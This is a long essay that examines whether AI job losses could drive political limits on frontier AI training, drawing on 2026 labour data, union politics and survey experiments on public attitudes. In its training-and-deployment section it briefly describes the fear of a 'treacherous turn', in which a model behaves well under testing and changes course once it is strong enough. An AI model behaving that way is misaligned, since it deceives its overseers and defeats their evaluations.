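# Job losses from AI as a political route to slowing AI development

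## How job losses could lead to limits on AI: the steps of the argument

For several years some researchers and campaigners have urged governments to slow development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, mostly by warning that people could lose control of them. They have had little success. In early 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published a letter calling for a six-month pause on training any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Companies largely ignored it, according to Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025). Many of the same people signed a stronger demand in October 2025.

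Some people who worry about AI safety hope that job losses will lead to limits on AI. They argue that AI will put people out of work, and that the resulting anger will force the limits that fear of a distant catastrophe could not. Others who share the safety worry expect the anger to produce workplace rules and payments to workers while companies keep building AI. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based and the debate is loudest.

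### Training and deployment

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, and training sets their values. The company feeds the model huge quantities of text and other data, measures how wrong its predictions are, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In later rounds, the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. Training the most capable models, known as frontier training, takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, running for weeks or months. The chips must exchange results constantly, so companies pack them together in data centres with fast cabling and heavy cooling. Each one uses as much electricity as a sizeable town, and these buildings are the only part of AI development that a town council can refuse.

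Deployment is the use of a finished model by companies, governments or the public. Producing a single answer takes a small fraction of the computing power that training took. Displacement, the loss of work to a machine, comes from deployment, for example when a firm hires fewer junior accountants because a finished model does the work they used to do. A training run by itself doesn't eliminate any jobs, and a company can train a model and then keep it for its own staff.

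The people who want AI slowed for safety reasons worry mainly about training. The leading companies are trying to build systems that exceed humans at nearly all mental tasks, which campaigners and some bills call superintelligence, and nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system would pursue the goals its makers intended. PauseAI, a group that wants development paused, points out in its 2026 campaign text *AI is not just coming for your job* that many prominent AI scientists have warned of human extinction. One fear is that a model could behave well in every test, then stop doing so once it was strong enough, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. On that view, such a model would be dangerous inside the company, before its release to customers.

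### Seven links

The route from job losses to a limit on frontier training runs through these steps:

1. AI displaces workers, through layoffs or through hiring that never happens.
2. People notice, and blame AI for it.
3. They demand that the government act.
4. Unions and politicians take up the demand.
5. A law passes.
6. The law binds frontier training, and not only the use of AI at work.
7. It does so before companies have built the systems that the safety campaigners fear.

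The route fails if any of its seven steps fails. Suppose an optimist gives each step an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held. The chance that all seven hold is then 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent. At 90 per cent a step, it is still slightly under half. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how someone can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

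One step of the argument can fail if employers don't publicly attribute layoffs to AI. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul had the state change the notices that employers must file before mass layoffs so that they would disclose whether AI or automation was a cause. Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* reported that, according to the state's labour department, no employer had yet named AI. Businesses feared a public backlash, although Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas thought the reluctance might be fading as executives tried to justify their spending to shareholders. Firms can also blame AI wrongly. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who writes on the politics of AI, said in ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, a 2026 interview, that firms already attribute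 to AI layoffs that have little to do with it. Those layoffs may have as much political effect as ones that AI did cause.

### What a backlash can produce

The sixth link needs the most care, because "doing something about AI and jobs" covers three quite different kinds of measure.

A job protection is a law or contract term that restricts how an employer may use AI in place of workers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the Teamsters, a union best known for representing truck drivers, have backed a Massachusetts bill that would require a human safety operator in autonomous vehicles. A driverless taxi would need a paid person on board, but the company behind it could still train any driving software it liked.

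Compensation gives money, services or ownership stakes to people who lose out because of AI, without restricting AI itself. One example is Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed sovereign wealth fund, which would begin with a one-time 50 per cent tax on AI companies' stock (Garekar, 2026, *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*). Older, more modest versions include the wage insurance and early retirement that governments have offered to redundant steelworkers.

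A frontier limit restricts the training or release of the most capable models. In the October 2025 statement, private citizens called for an outright prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement has no legal force.

Only a frontier limit does directly what the safety campaigners want. A data-centre moratorium, a temporary ban on building large computing sites, would restrict the machinery that training needs, though its supporters often back it because of electricity bills and noise. But it would leave existing sites running, and Leicht pointed out in the ChinaTalk interview that companies can build in allied countries such as Australia.

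Even a demand for a pause can be mainly about compensating workers. Sanders has called for a halt to AI development until workers have ample safety nets, Wilkins reported in *Injury to One* after union leaders joined the senator at a conference in April 2026. A pause on those terms alone could end once the payments began, regardless of progress in safety research.

### Unions, federations and bargaining

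A union lets workers deal with their employer together instead of one by one. In collective bargaining, the union and the employer negotiate a contract on pay and conditions for everyone the union represents. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* reported that unions typically seek AI clauses requiring management to train existing workers on new tools or keep skilled staff. Employers want to reserve the right to adopt the technology, though they must still give the union notice and discuss the effects.

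The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of unions in the United States, mostly lobbies, campaigns and coordinates, and leaves bargaining to its member unions. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) quotes AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler calling the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous".

A union contract binds only the parties that sign it. A nurses' union can bargain with a hospital over what software it installs on its wards, but the company that trained the software is not part of those negotiations. Unless workers organise inside the AI companies, unions can influence the training of frontier models only through legislatures and elections.

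### The case for the route

Work affects nearly everyone, while the safety risks of AI feel remote to most people. Early in 2025, Leicht's *AI Policy & Labor Politics* explained why jobs matter so widely. People know when they or their neighbours lose a job, unemployment figures are always in the news, and job security strongly affects how people vote. Parties also have long experience of campaigning for jobs, so according to Leicht, politicians could reuse old plans at the first bad headline. Leicht added that AI may affect most sectors and regions at once, which makes the losses harder for the rest of society to dismiss as someone else's problem.

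The public is less concerned about extinction. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 article in Transformer, cites a 2025 poll in which extinction ranked last among AI concerns in every demographic group. A protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Even sympathisers can find the threat hard to feel. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes seeing the graphs of AI progress go up but not feeling it.

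Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) give the fullest academic statement of the argument in *Automation and its Discontents*. They argue that mass unemployment would be harder to explain away than AI accidents, which three other philosophers had suggested campaigners allow to happen and use as warning shots to win a ban on dangerous research. Companies can dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, a huge one may come too late to help, and there may be no accident before the fatal one. Mass unemployment would also bring in unions and small businesses with money at stake, and labour movements might coordinate across borders better than a small elite of safety organisations could. A well-founded expectation of job losses might be enough, even before they happen.

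Sterri and Skjelbred's version of the argument depends on jobs disappearing quickly. If the losses are gradual, new kinds of work appear, governments quiet discontent with small concessions, and people without jobs blame themselves for failing to retrain. Sterri and Skjelbred conclude that, in the short run, those who want a ban might have to oppose measures that ease the effects of job losses, such as labour protections, taxes on AI deployment and a basic income, because these reduce the anger needed to win a limit on frontier AI. They grant that this strategy is "ethically dubious" and could backfire if the public learned of it. They also warn that mass unemployment could strengthen authoritarian politics, which would make international agreement less likely.

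Campaigners have generally taken a gentler approach, using job fears to introduce people to AI risk. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the public, told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". PauseAI is collecting workers' stories and seeking allies in the unions to help win binding limits on frontier AI development.

The journalist Garrison Lovely goes further and tries to merge the two causes. Lovely's book *Obsolete*, published in September 2026, treats replacing human labour as the purpose of the AI industry, and the companies' own statements partly support this. Jacobin's review of the book, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), lists odd alliances that AI already produces, such as Steve Bannon with Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. In *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, a summer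 2026 post in the Obsolete newsletter, Lovely called stopping the project a "nearly universally appealing" solution. If voters came to see replacing human labour as the industry's purpose, objecting to the loss of their jobs would also mean objecting to AI training.

### The case against it

Some doubts concern the early steps of the argument. Garekar observed that AI job losses are scattered, unlike the factory closures that emptied particular towns in the Midwest, and that unions represent only a fraction of the white-collar workers at risk. A March 2026 post on Schneier on Security, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, judged that arguments pitting humans against machines, including those about job losses, had "limited political salience" compared with anger at the alliance of government and big technology companies. That judgment was about the debate of 2025, and sentiment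 has moved quickly since.

The more serious objection accepts the first five links in the argument but rejects the sixth. Leicht, who did much to explain why job losses are politically powerful, also makes this objection. In the ChinaTalk interview, held before the midterm elections of November 2026, the host suggested that 10 per cent unemployment might make a pause thinkable. Leicht agreed that a pause on deployment would follow, but doubted that a pause on development would. People would be alarmed that AI was suddenly everywhere, and the natural remedy would be to limit where it is used. Companies could then keep their models in-house and go on improving them. This is a forecast, since no country has yet been through such a shock, but it fits the kinds of remedy already available to politicians. In his 2025 essay *AI & Jobs*, Leicht suggested that politicians close to the unions could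 endorse rules like those that restrict automation at American ports. He also argued that both parties had good reason to avoid overt barriers to adoption, the Republicans to keep their allies in the technology industry and the Democrats to avoid looking afraid of technology.

A movement might also drift from its original aims before it reached a legislature. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, argued in September 2025 that people who join because of jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies will eventually decide what the movement asks for. Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, so supporters may count it as a victory when a company withdraws a model from sale but keeps using it internally, which could be worse for safety. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied in Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the groups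 that organise will shape the result.

Sterri and Skjelbred concede much of Leicht's main point. They write that a ban on deployment would probably not stop research, because investors could fund it while they waited for the ban to weaken. Yet in answering the objection that a labour backlash would come too late, they argue that investors will not fund more powerful models until they see profitable products, so widespread automation should arrive before the most dangerous systems do. These claims are in tension. If investors are patient, training could continue despite restrictions on use, and danger may come before mass unemployment. But if investors need to see profits first, strict enough job protections could cut off funding for frontier training without restricting it directly. SpaceX appears to take this second possibility seriously. According to Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost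 investors* (2026), the company warned in its prospectus that social disruption could lead to restrictions on the use of AI, and that these could hurt its ability to develop the technology.

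## What job losses people can see, and whom they blame

Americans had probably begun to lose work to AI by late 2026, mostly because employers in some fields were hiring fewer people. There had been no wave of layoffs. This is a problem for anyone who hopes job losses will turn voters against AI, because people notice layoffs far more readily than jobs that are never advertised.

### A year without a layoff wave

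In November 2026, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs concluded that the US layoff rate had stayed historically low (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). Many people had begun the year expecting mass layoffs. Employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, about 1 per cent of employees, which is normal turnover for the American economy. New claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record. Unemployment fell to 4 per cent that month, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000 (Scripps News, 2026, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*).

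Goldman's economists estimated in June that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. That is too small to see in the monthly jobs report, because the sampling error on the national total is more than 100,000 in either direction.

Layoffs that companies attribute to AI are easier to count. Goldman put them at 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). American employers typically lay off about that many people in four days. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It also counts layoffs when they are announced, though they can take years to carry out. For example, Procter & Gamble's plan to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent runs to 2030 (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*).

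The number of announced job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tallies announced cuts and the reasons employers give, counted 38,579 cuts citing AI in May, a record and about 40 per cent of that month's total, but 1,265 in October. People who followed the news in May could easily have formed the opposite impression from people who followed it in October. In November AI accounted for 28 per cent of cuts, or roughly 21,000, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), and consumer goods makers and insurers had joined the technology companies in citing it. Yet Blumenfeld reported that total announced cuts for the year were 41 per cent lower than in the same months of 2025.

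### The jobs that nobody filled

Missing hires are jobs that employers would have filled if earlier trends had continued. The largest recent estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that funds training for workers whose jobs AI may change. Their researchers calculated that if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, there would now be about 33.4 million such jobs. The actual number is about 31.9 million, so 1.5 million are missing (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

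This method measures a gap but does not show what caused it. The researchers point to higher interest rates and to companies shedding staff they had hired in the pandemic boom. The decline also began only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few companies had reorganised any work around it, so the early part probably had other causes. Job advertisements give better evidence that AI played a role. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

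Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb founded RAISE US with more than $500 million to prepare workers for AI, and its partners include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). The group has reason to take worker displacement seriously, but little reason to turn the public against AI.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. The economists ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and split them into five equal groups. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about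 11 per cent after November 2022, while in the other three it grew by about 10 per cent. The economists report a 19 per cent shortfall, meaning that employment in the exposed groups is 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the others.

Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. The shortfall came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, and it appeared mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent across all ages, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. A newspaper reader could take "19 per cent" to mean mass job losses, which the data do not show.

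The economists do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they compare workers in occupations with similar levels of education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which summarizes their results, adds that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring had become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation. In favor of AI as the cause, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms.

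According to the consultancy McKinsey, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York instead attribute much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work, which makes novices harder to train. The Stanford team adjusted for remote work and still found the gap. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the decline began before the chatbot's release. In 2025, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and Brookings, a Washington think tank, found that the mix of occupations was still broadly stable 33 months after that release.

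Evidence from other countries is just as mixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a national study in Denmark found no discernible link between AI and total employment, while a British study found that firms highly exposed to AI had slowed their hiring, particularly for junior posts. Overall, the evidence suggests that AI has made it harder for some young people to start a career, though economists still dispute by how much.

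### Why missing hires make weak politics

Job losses from a plant closure are easy to see. On 19 September 1977 the Youngstown Sheet and Tube Company announced that it would shut most of a steelworks in Campbell, Ohio, cutting about 5,000 jobs. People there still call the day Black Monday. Everyone affected knew the date and the company's name, and most of them knew one another. Their union, mayor and member of Congress all had to respond. The Burning Glass gap is about 300 times as large, but nobody can say when or where it happened.

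A 23-year-old who applies for two hundred jobs and hears nothing back cannot tell whether she was passed over because of AI, a hiring freeze or a better candidate. Because she never had the job, no union represents her and no employer owes her severance pay. Since 1988 federal law has required large employers to give 60 days' notice of plant closures and mass layoffs, but a company that stops advertising junior jobs need not tell anyone. New York's question about AI therefore could not be used to count these lost openings, even if every employer answered honestly.

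Young people also vote less than their parents, who notice when a graduate moves back home. Missing hires may therefore have more political effect than one would expect from the numbers alone. But parents could blame the Federal Reserve, a university, an employer or AI.

By contrast, the jobs that AI creates are easy to see. Lichtenberg reported a Goldman estimate that construction employment tied to data centres has risen 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, but until then governors can publicize them by visiting the sites.

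AI layoffs may come later, during a recession that hides their cause. Companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share of Americans in routine work, such as clerks and machine operators, dropped during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. After the 2008 crash, the public could direct its anger at banks. If AI layoffs come in the next recession, most people who lose their jobs will have an obvious explanation other than AI.

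### Why a company might blame AI

Some of the layoffs that companies attribute to AI would have happened anyway. A chief executive who says that AI lets the company do more with fewer people makes it look modern and about to become more profitable, whereas blaming weak sales or overhiring in 2021 means admitting a problem to investors. Such claims about AI can exceed its actual results. In a survey described in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), some of the companies whose executives saw no productivity gain from AI were still cutting jobs.

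AI can also cause layoffs in jobs that no model could do, because some companies are cutting their wage bills to pay for AI equipment and buildings. Goldman estimates that companies worldwide will spend more than $1 trillion on these in 2026. Andy Challenger argued in April that money for jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the people in them.

How a company explains job cuts also depends on its audience. Employers did not mention AI in their New York layoff notices, but in announcements that investors read, they blamed it for thousands of cuts in one month. Neither source is a reliable measure of AI's effect on jobs. The announcements matter more politically because they reach the news, and workers have little reason to doubt their own employer when it says AI took their jobs.

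### Whom voters blamed for robots

People often blamed something else for jobs lost to earlier automation. *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss* (2021), by the political scientist Diana Mutz, found that Americans tended to blame trade for losses of manufacturing jobs that economists attributed mainly to automation. In *Misattributed Blame?* (2022), Nicole Wu looked for the same pattern among the workers most at risk. She took people's occupations from the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large, representative survey of voters, and matched them to estimates of how easily machines could do those jobs. Workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free-trade agreements and to want less immigration, even after Wu allowed for the usual explanations of those views.

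Blame placed on trade is not always misattributed. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) estimates that Chinese competition eliminated 2 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. Imports and machines often hit the same factories, so a worker who blamed China could be partly right. Wu's survey also shows only a correlation, so it cannot prove that fear of machines turned into hostility to foreigners.

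Frey, Berger and Chen, in *Political Machinery* (2018), estimated how many industrial robots each local labour market in the United States had gained, and compared this with the area's swing towards Donald Trump in 2016. Areas that gained more robots swung further, after allowing for trade and offshoring. They calculated that if robot use had not grown in the years before the election, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency. A small effect was enough to change the result because Trump won each of these states by less than one percentage point.

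The pattern is similar in Europe. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), by Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, covers voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Surveys usually record people's current jobs, so a man who lost a factory job to a robot and now works in a shop appears to be a shop worker unaffected by robots. The researchers therefore used each person's age, sex, education and region to predict what work they would have done before the robots came, and multiplied the vulnerability of that work by the pace of robot adoption in their country. Voters with higher exposure were more likely to support radical-right parties. They were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics.

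Job losses moved votes to politicians who blamed foreigners. Trump offered tariffs and a border wall, and the European radical right campaigned mainly on immigration. Neither voting study shows that voters wanted fewer robots, and factories kept installing them.

### Whether AI is easier to blame

There are good reasons to expect AI to attract more of the blame than industrial robots did. Few voters could name a company that makes industrial robots, whereas more than a billion people use AI, and the companies behind it are among the most famous in the world. Their leaders have also predicted job losses publicly. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. Challenger also now publishes a monthly count of AI layoffs,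 which gives the press a figure to report.

But the companies have changed their message. By May 2026 Amodei was citing the Jevons paradox, the idea that when something becomes cheaper to produce, people may want so much more of it that total use rises. On this view, workers whose jobs are 90 per cent automated would be kept busy by the remaining tenth. According to Lichtenberg, the political writer Richard Hanania argued in November that one had to try very hard to see any movement towards Amodei's original prediction. When a warning doesn't come true on time, people can find it easier to ignore the next one.

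People also still blame foreigners for job losses. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which let American companies hire skilled workers from abroad. In his proclamation, he cited high unemployment among young computing graduates and blamed it on immigration. Economists were looking for effects of AI in the same group.

People who blame AI for job losses must still decide which company to blame. When a consumer goods maker or an insurer announces that automation will shrink its workforce, the news names that employer and seldom the developer of the model. Anger at the employer leads most naturally to rules about how employers use AI. For that anger to lead to limits on frontier training, voters would have to direct it at the company that built the software instead of the one that dismissed them.

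## What people ask for when they fear AI will take jobs

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports a March survey of 6,594 Americans by the firm, which tests campaign videos for their effect on support for Democrats. The survey asked what the government should put first in protecting people from AI job losses, and did not offer slowing AI down as an answer. New, well-paid jobs came top with 54 per cent, while 17 per cent chose direct payments and 15 per cent wanted no intervention.

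A poll like this cannot show that fear of losing work produces the demand. Golin and Rauh (2023) found in *The Impact of Fear of Automation* that American workers who were certain of losing their job to a machine within ten years wanted an average income tax of about a third, while those with no such fear wanted less than 15 per cent. But the fearful workers were also younger and less educated on average, and might have wanted higher taxes anyway. Survey experiments avoid this problem by showing a text or video about automation to a random subset of respondents, then asking everyone the same questions. Because the groups are chosen at random, any sizeable gap between their answers comes from the text or video.

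### Alarming messages about the economy

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest of these experiments, a survey of 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some respondents read a statement by a fictitious politician, and the rest read nothing. In one version, the politician predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. In another, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI. A balanced version combined elements of both.

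Among people who read nothing, 66 per cent already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. Reading a pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points. The increase was 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany, where it could be due to chance. The pessimistic statement also raised the share who mentioned job losses as a reason by 12.1 points. Reading an optimistic statement lowered demand for intervention by 2.6 points.

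People wanted politicians to act, but this did not lead them to favor any particular policy. They were asked about nine policies. Reading any of the three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased their support for regulating technology companies, redistribution and education. Thinking about AI may have been enough to cause the increase.

The researchers also tested whether people would act on their views by offering them three real petitions on Change.org. The pessimistic statement did not make people more willing to sign, except those over 65, whose willingness to sign the pessimistic petition rose by about 8 points. The other two statements cut willingness by 3 points or slightly more. About 43 per cent of the sample said they would sign a petition, and around 3 per cent did. Scaled up to the US population, that would be 6.8 million signatures. But just over half of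 those who signed chose the balanced petition, which called on governments to both promote AI and protect workers. Someone with that view would have little reason to support a halt to frontier training.

About two months later the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again, and the groups no longer differed in their views on policy. A sample that small could miss a remaining effect of three or four points, and other major news had broken in the meantime, including Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government. Still, a politician who wants speeches like these to create lasting demand for action would have to keep making them.

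The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people respond differently when job losses from AI seem closer. They surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024, according to *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), from Menon's university, UC Merced. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and a fourth read no date. Nearer dates hardly changed people's views on retraining, a universal basic income or other government responses. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about losing work, which Menon and Zhang suggest may be because it sounded more believable. Campaigners who expect a shock within two or three years may therefore find that people discount the warning because it is urgent.

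Both experiments asked people to imagine a future economy. *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit 2022) instead used a news story about a food manufacturer laying off a fifth of its workforce. All 2,977 American respondents read about the layoffs, but only some were told that machines would replace the workers. This separates the effect of blaming machines from the effect of reading about layoffs. Naming machines as the cause did not change average support for six policies, which ranged from retraining to tariffs. Respondents who were told about the machines were more likely to think the firm was justified.

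Ladreit also looked separately at people who said they had already lost work to robots or foreign competition. When the story gave no cause for the layoffs, they supported tariffs and immigration limits more than others did. Naming machines as the cause removed this difference but did not make them want tighter rules for firms. Telling people the true cause of a layoff may therefore weaken the tendency to blame foreigners that earlier automation encouraged.

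Public support for government help also seems to hold when people come to see automation as fairer. In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues tested this in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Some respondents read a story about a manufacturer adopting new technology that mentioned only the costs. Others also learned about the benefits, either in general terms or in a table showing prices and the numbers of skilled and unskilled workers before and after. The general description raised the perceived fairness of the firm's decision from an average of 3.2 to 3.7, and the table raised it by a smaller amount. Support for each of the eight policies listed changed by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

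### Threats to a worker's own job

In spring 2022 Golin and Rauh asked 4,284 Americans in the labour force how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation within ten years. The average answer was 35 per cent. Half the sample then saw a figure for their own occupation next to their own guess. The figure was the average guess of workers in similar jobs in an earlier survey, although the researchers told some respondents that it came from experts at Oxford. The stated source made little difference.

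The effect depended on how far the figure exceeded a person's own guess. Compared with the control group, workers who learned that the risk was at least 50 points higher than they had thought wanted an average income tax 4 points higher and a basic income roughly twice as large, on the researchers' measure. They also put their chance of joining or staying in a union 9.3 points higher. Learning that the risk was lower than expected had little effect on any of these. Learning that it was higher did not make workers more inclined to retrain or change occupation.

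This is encouraging for the part of the argument that relies on unions, at least if people do what they tell pollsters. Another result is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to win through elections. The worse the news, the more likely workers were to say they would not vote at all, by about 5 points for a gap of 100 between the figure and their guess. The estimate is imprecise and measures only what workers said they would do. But if workers respond to the threat by withdrawing from politics, politicians will feel less pressure than the polls suggest.

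In an unpublished 2025 manuscript, *What If You See It?*, Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. According to Battiston and colleagues' summary, the videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution. This result best supports the idea that fear for jobs makes people want to restrict the technology itself, though an automation tax would fall on employers and not on frontier training.

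Workers can also protect themselves without a law. In *Labor as Capital*, an experiment with 1,039 employed Americans, workers facing the prospect that AI could absorb their knowledge became more likely to evade monitoring. They also strongly supported owning the data their work produces, which is a claim to payment.

### Fear for the country

People tend to worry more about jobs in general than about their own. In the Blue Rose Research poll, 79 per cent were concerned that AI would leave young people with fewer openings, while 56 per cent were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to it within a year. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) found a wider gap in the United States and Germany, where a majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment but only a quarter worried about their own prospects. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial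 Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that American workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 per cent on average.

General messages widen the gap between people's worry about the country's jobs and their worry about their own. Ladreit's story about the food manufacturer made people more anxious about American jobs but no more worried about their own occupation, and none of Battiston and colleagues' statements significantly changed people's estimate of their own risk. Concern for the whole society, which political scientists call "sociotropic", can change how people vote even when they face no hardship themselves, as when people with secure jobs vote against a government because unemployment is high.

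Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including China, India and Brazil, in December 2025. Support for regulating AI was strong in every country and did not differ measurably by type of work. A political movement could therefore recruit well beyond the occupations most exposed to AI.

Concern for others may also lead people to support compensation more readily than restrictions. In July 2023 Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, gave 1,041 working-age British adults three office tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute. They told about half to use ChatGPT and the rest to work without it. Those who used it felt no more at risk themselves, and became 7 to 10 points less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses. They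 also became more supportive of government retraining. The researchers suggest that users expected to gain from AI and wanted help for people who would not. Everyone in the sample already had a ChatGPT account, so the result may not apply to people who avoid the technology.

Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. People who expected AI to harm workers and consumers preferred policies that delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and help with finding new work. The survey was not an experiment, so it cannot show whether persuading optimists that AI is a threat would change which policies they prefer.

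### Why the experiments disagree

What people ask for depends partly on whether the threat is personal. General warnings produced vague demands, while the two experiments that told people about the risk to their own occupation changed support for specific policies. Yet Haslberger and colleagues cite earlier studies by Zhang in which even job-specific information about automation changed people's beliefs but not their policy preferences. Golin and Rauh's result suggests one reason. They found the largest effects among people who had badly underestimated the risk, and a figure that confirms what people already believe gives them no reason to change their minds.

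The form of the threat may matter too. Workers shown a percentage learn that their income is in danger, and the obvious response is to ask for more income support. A video of a machine doing the work draws attention to the machine. Other experiments that made people think about technology as a risk have found similar support for restricting it. Haslberger and colleagues report that an experiment in Spain by Aina Gallego and colleagues increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensation. According to Ladreit's review, Nicole Wu found more demand for restricting companies' use of new technology after a story about automation. I put less weight on this explanation than on the personal one, because the studies also differ in country, year and the policies they offered.

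No survey experiment reproduces the experience of losing a job, because respondents read for a few minutes and then return to ordinary life. Ladreit mentions a study by Jeffrey and Matakos in which information about automation and inequality had little effect overall, but did appear to change views on redistribution among people who had recently suffered a setback at work. In Ladreit's own experiment, earlier unemployment made no difference to how people reacted to the story. The evidence that hardship makes people more receptive is therefore mixed. Real layoffs may have a larger effect than these messages did, but the experiments can't measure how much larger.

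These surveys are also old for a subject that changes this quickly. Golin and Rauh, and Ladreit, ran theirs in 2022, before ChatGPT, when "automation" mostly meant robots. Menon and Zhang, and Battiston and colleagues, ran theirs in 2024, before chief executives began regularly attributing layoffs to AI. By early 2026, Blue Rose Research ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, but no issue had risen faster over the previous year. A message that failed in 2024 might work now because people have seen news that supports it, or might still fail because they have heard it too often.

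Few results from 2026 are available yet. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) showed videos to 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. The videos covered AI's productivity benefits, its potential to displace workers, or an unrelated topic. The displacement video made managers markedly less inclined to adopt AI. So fear for jobs can slow deployment inside firms without a change in the law, as long as senior executives let managers decide.

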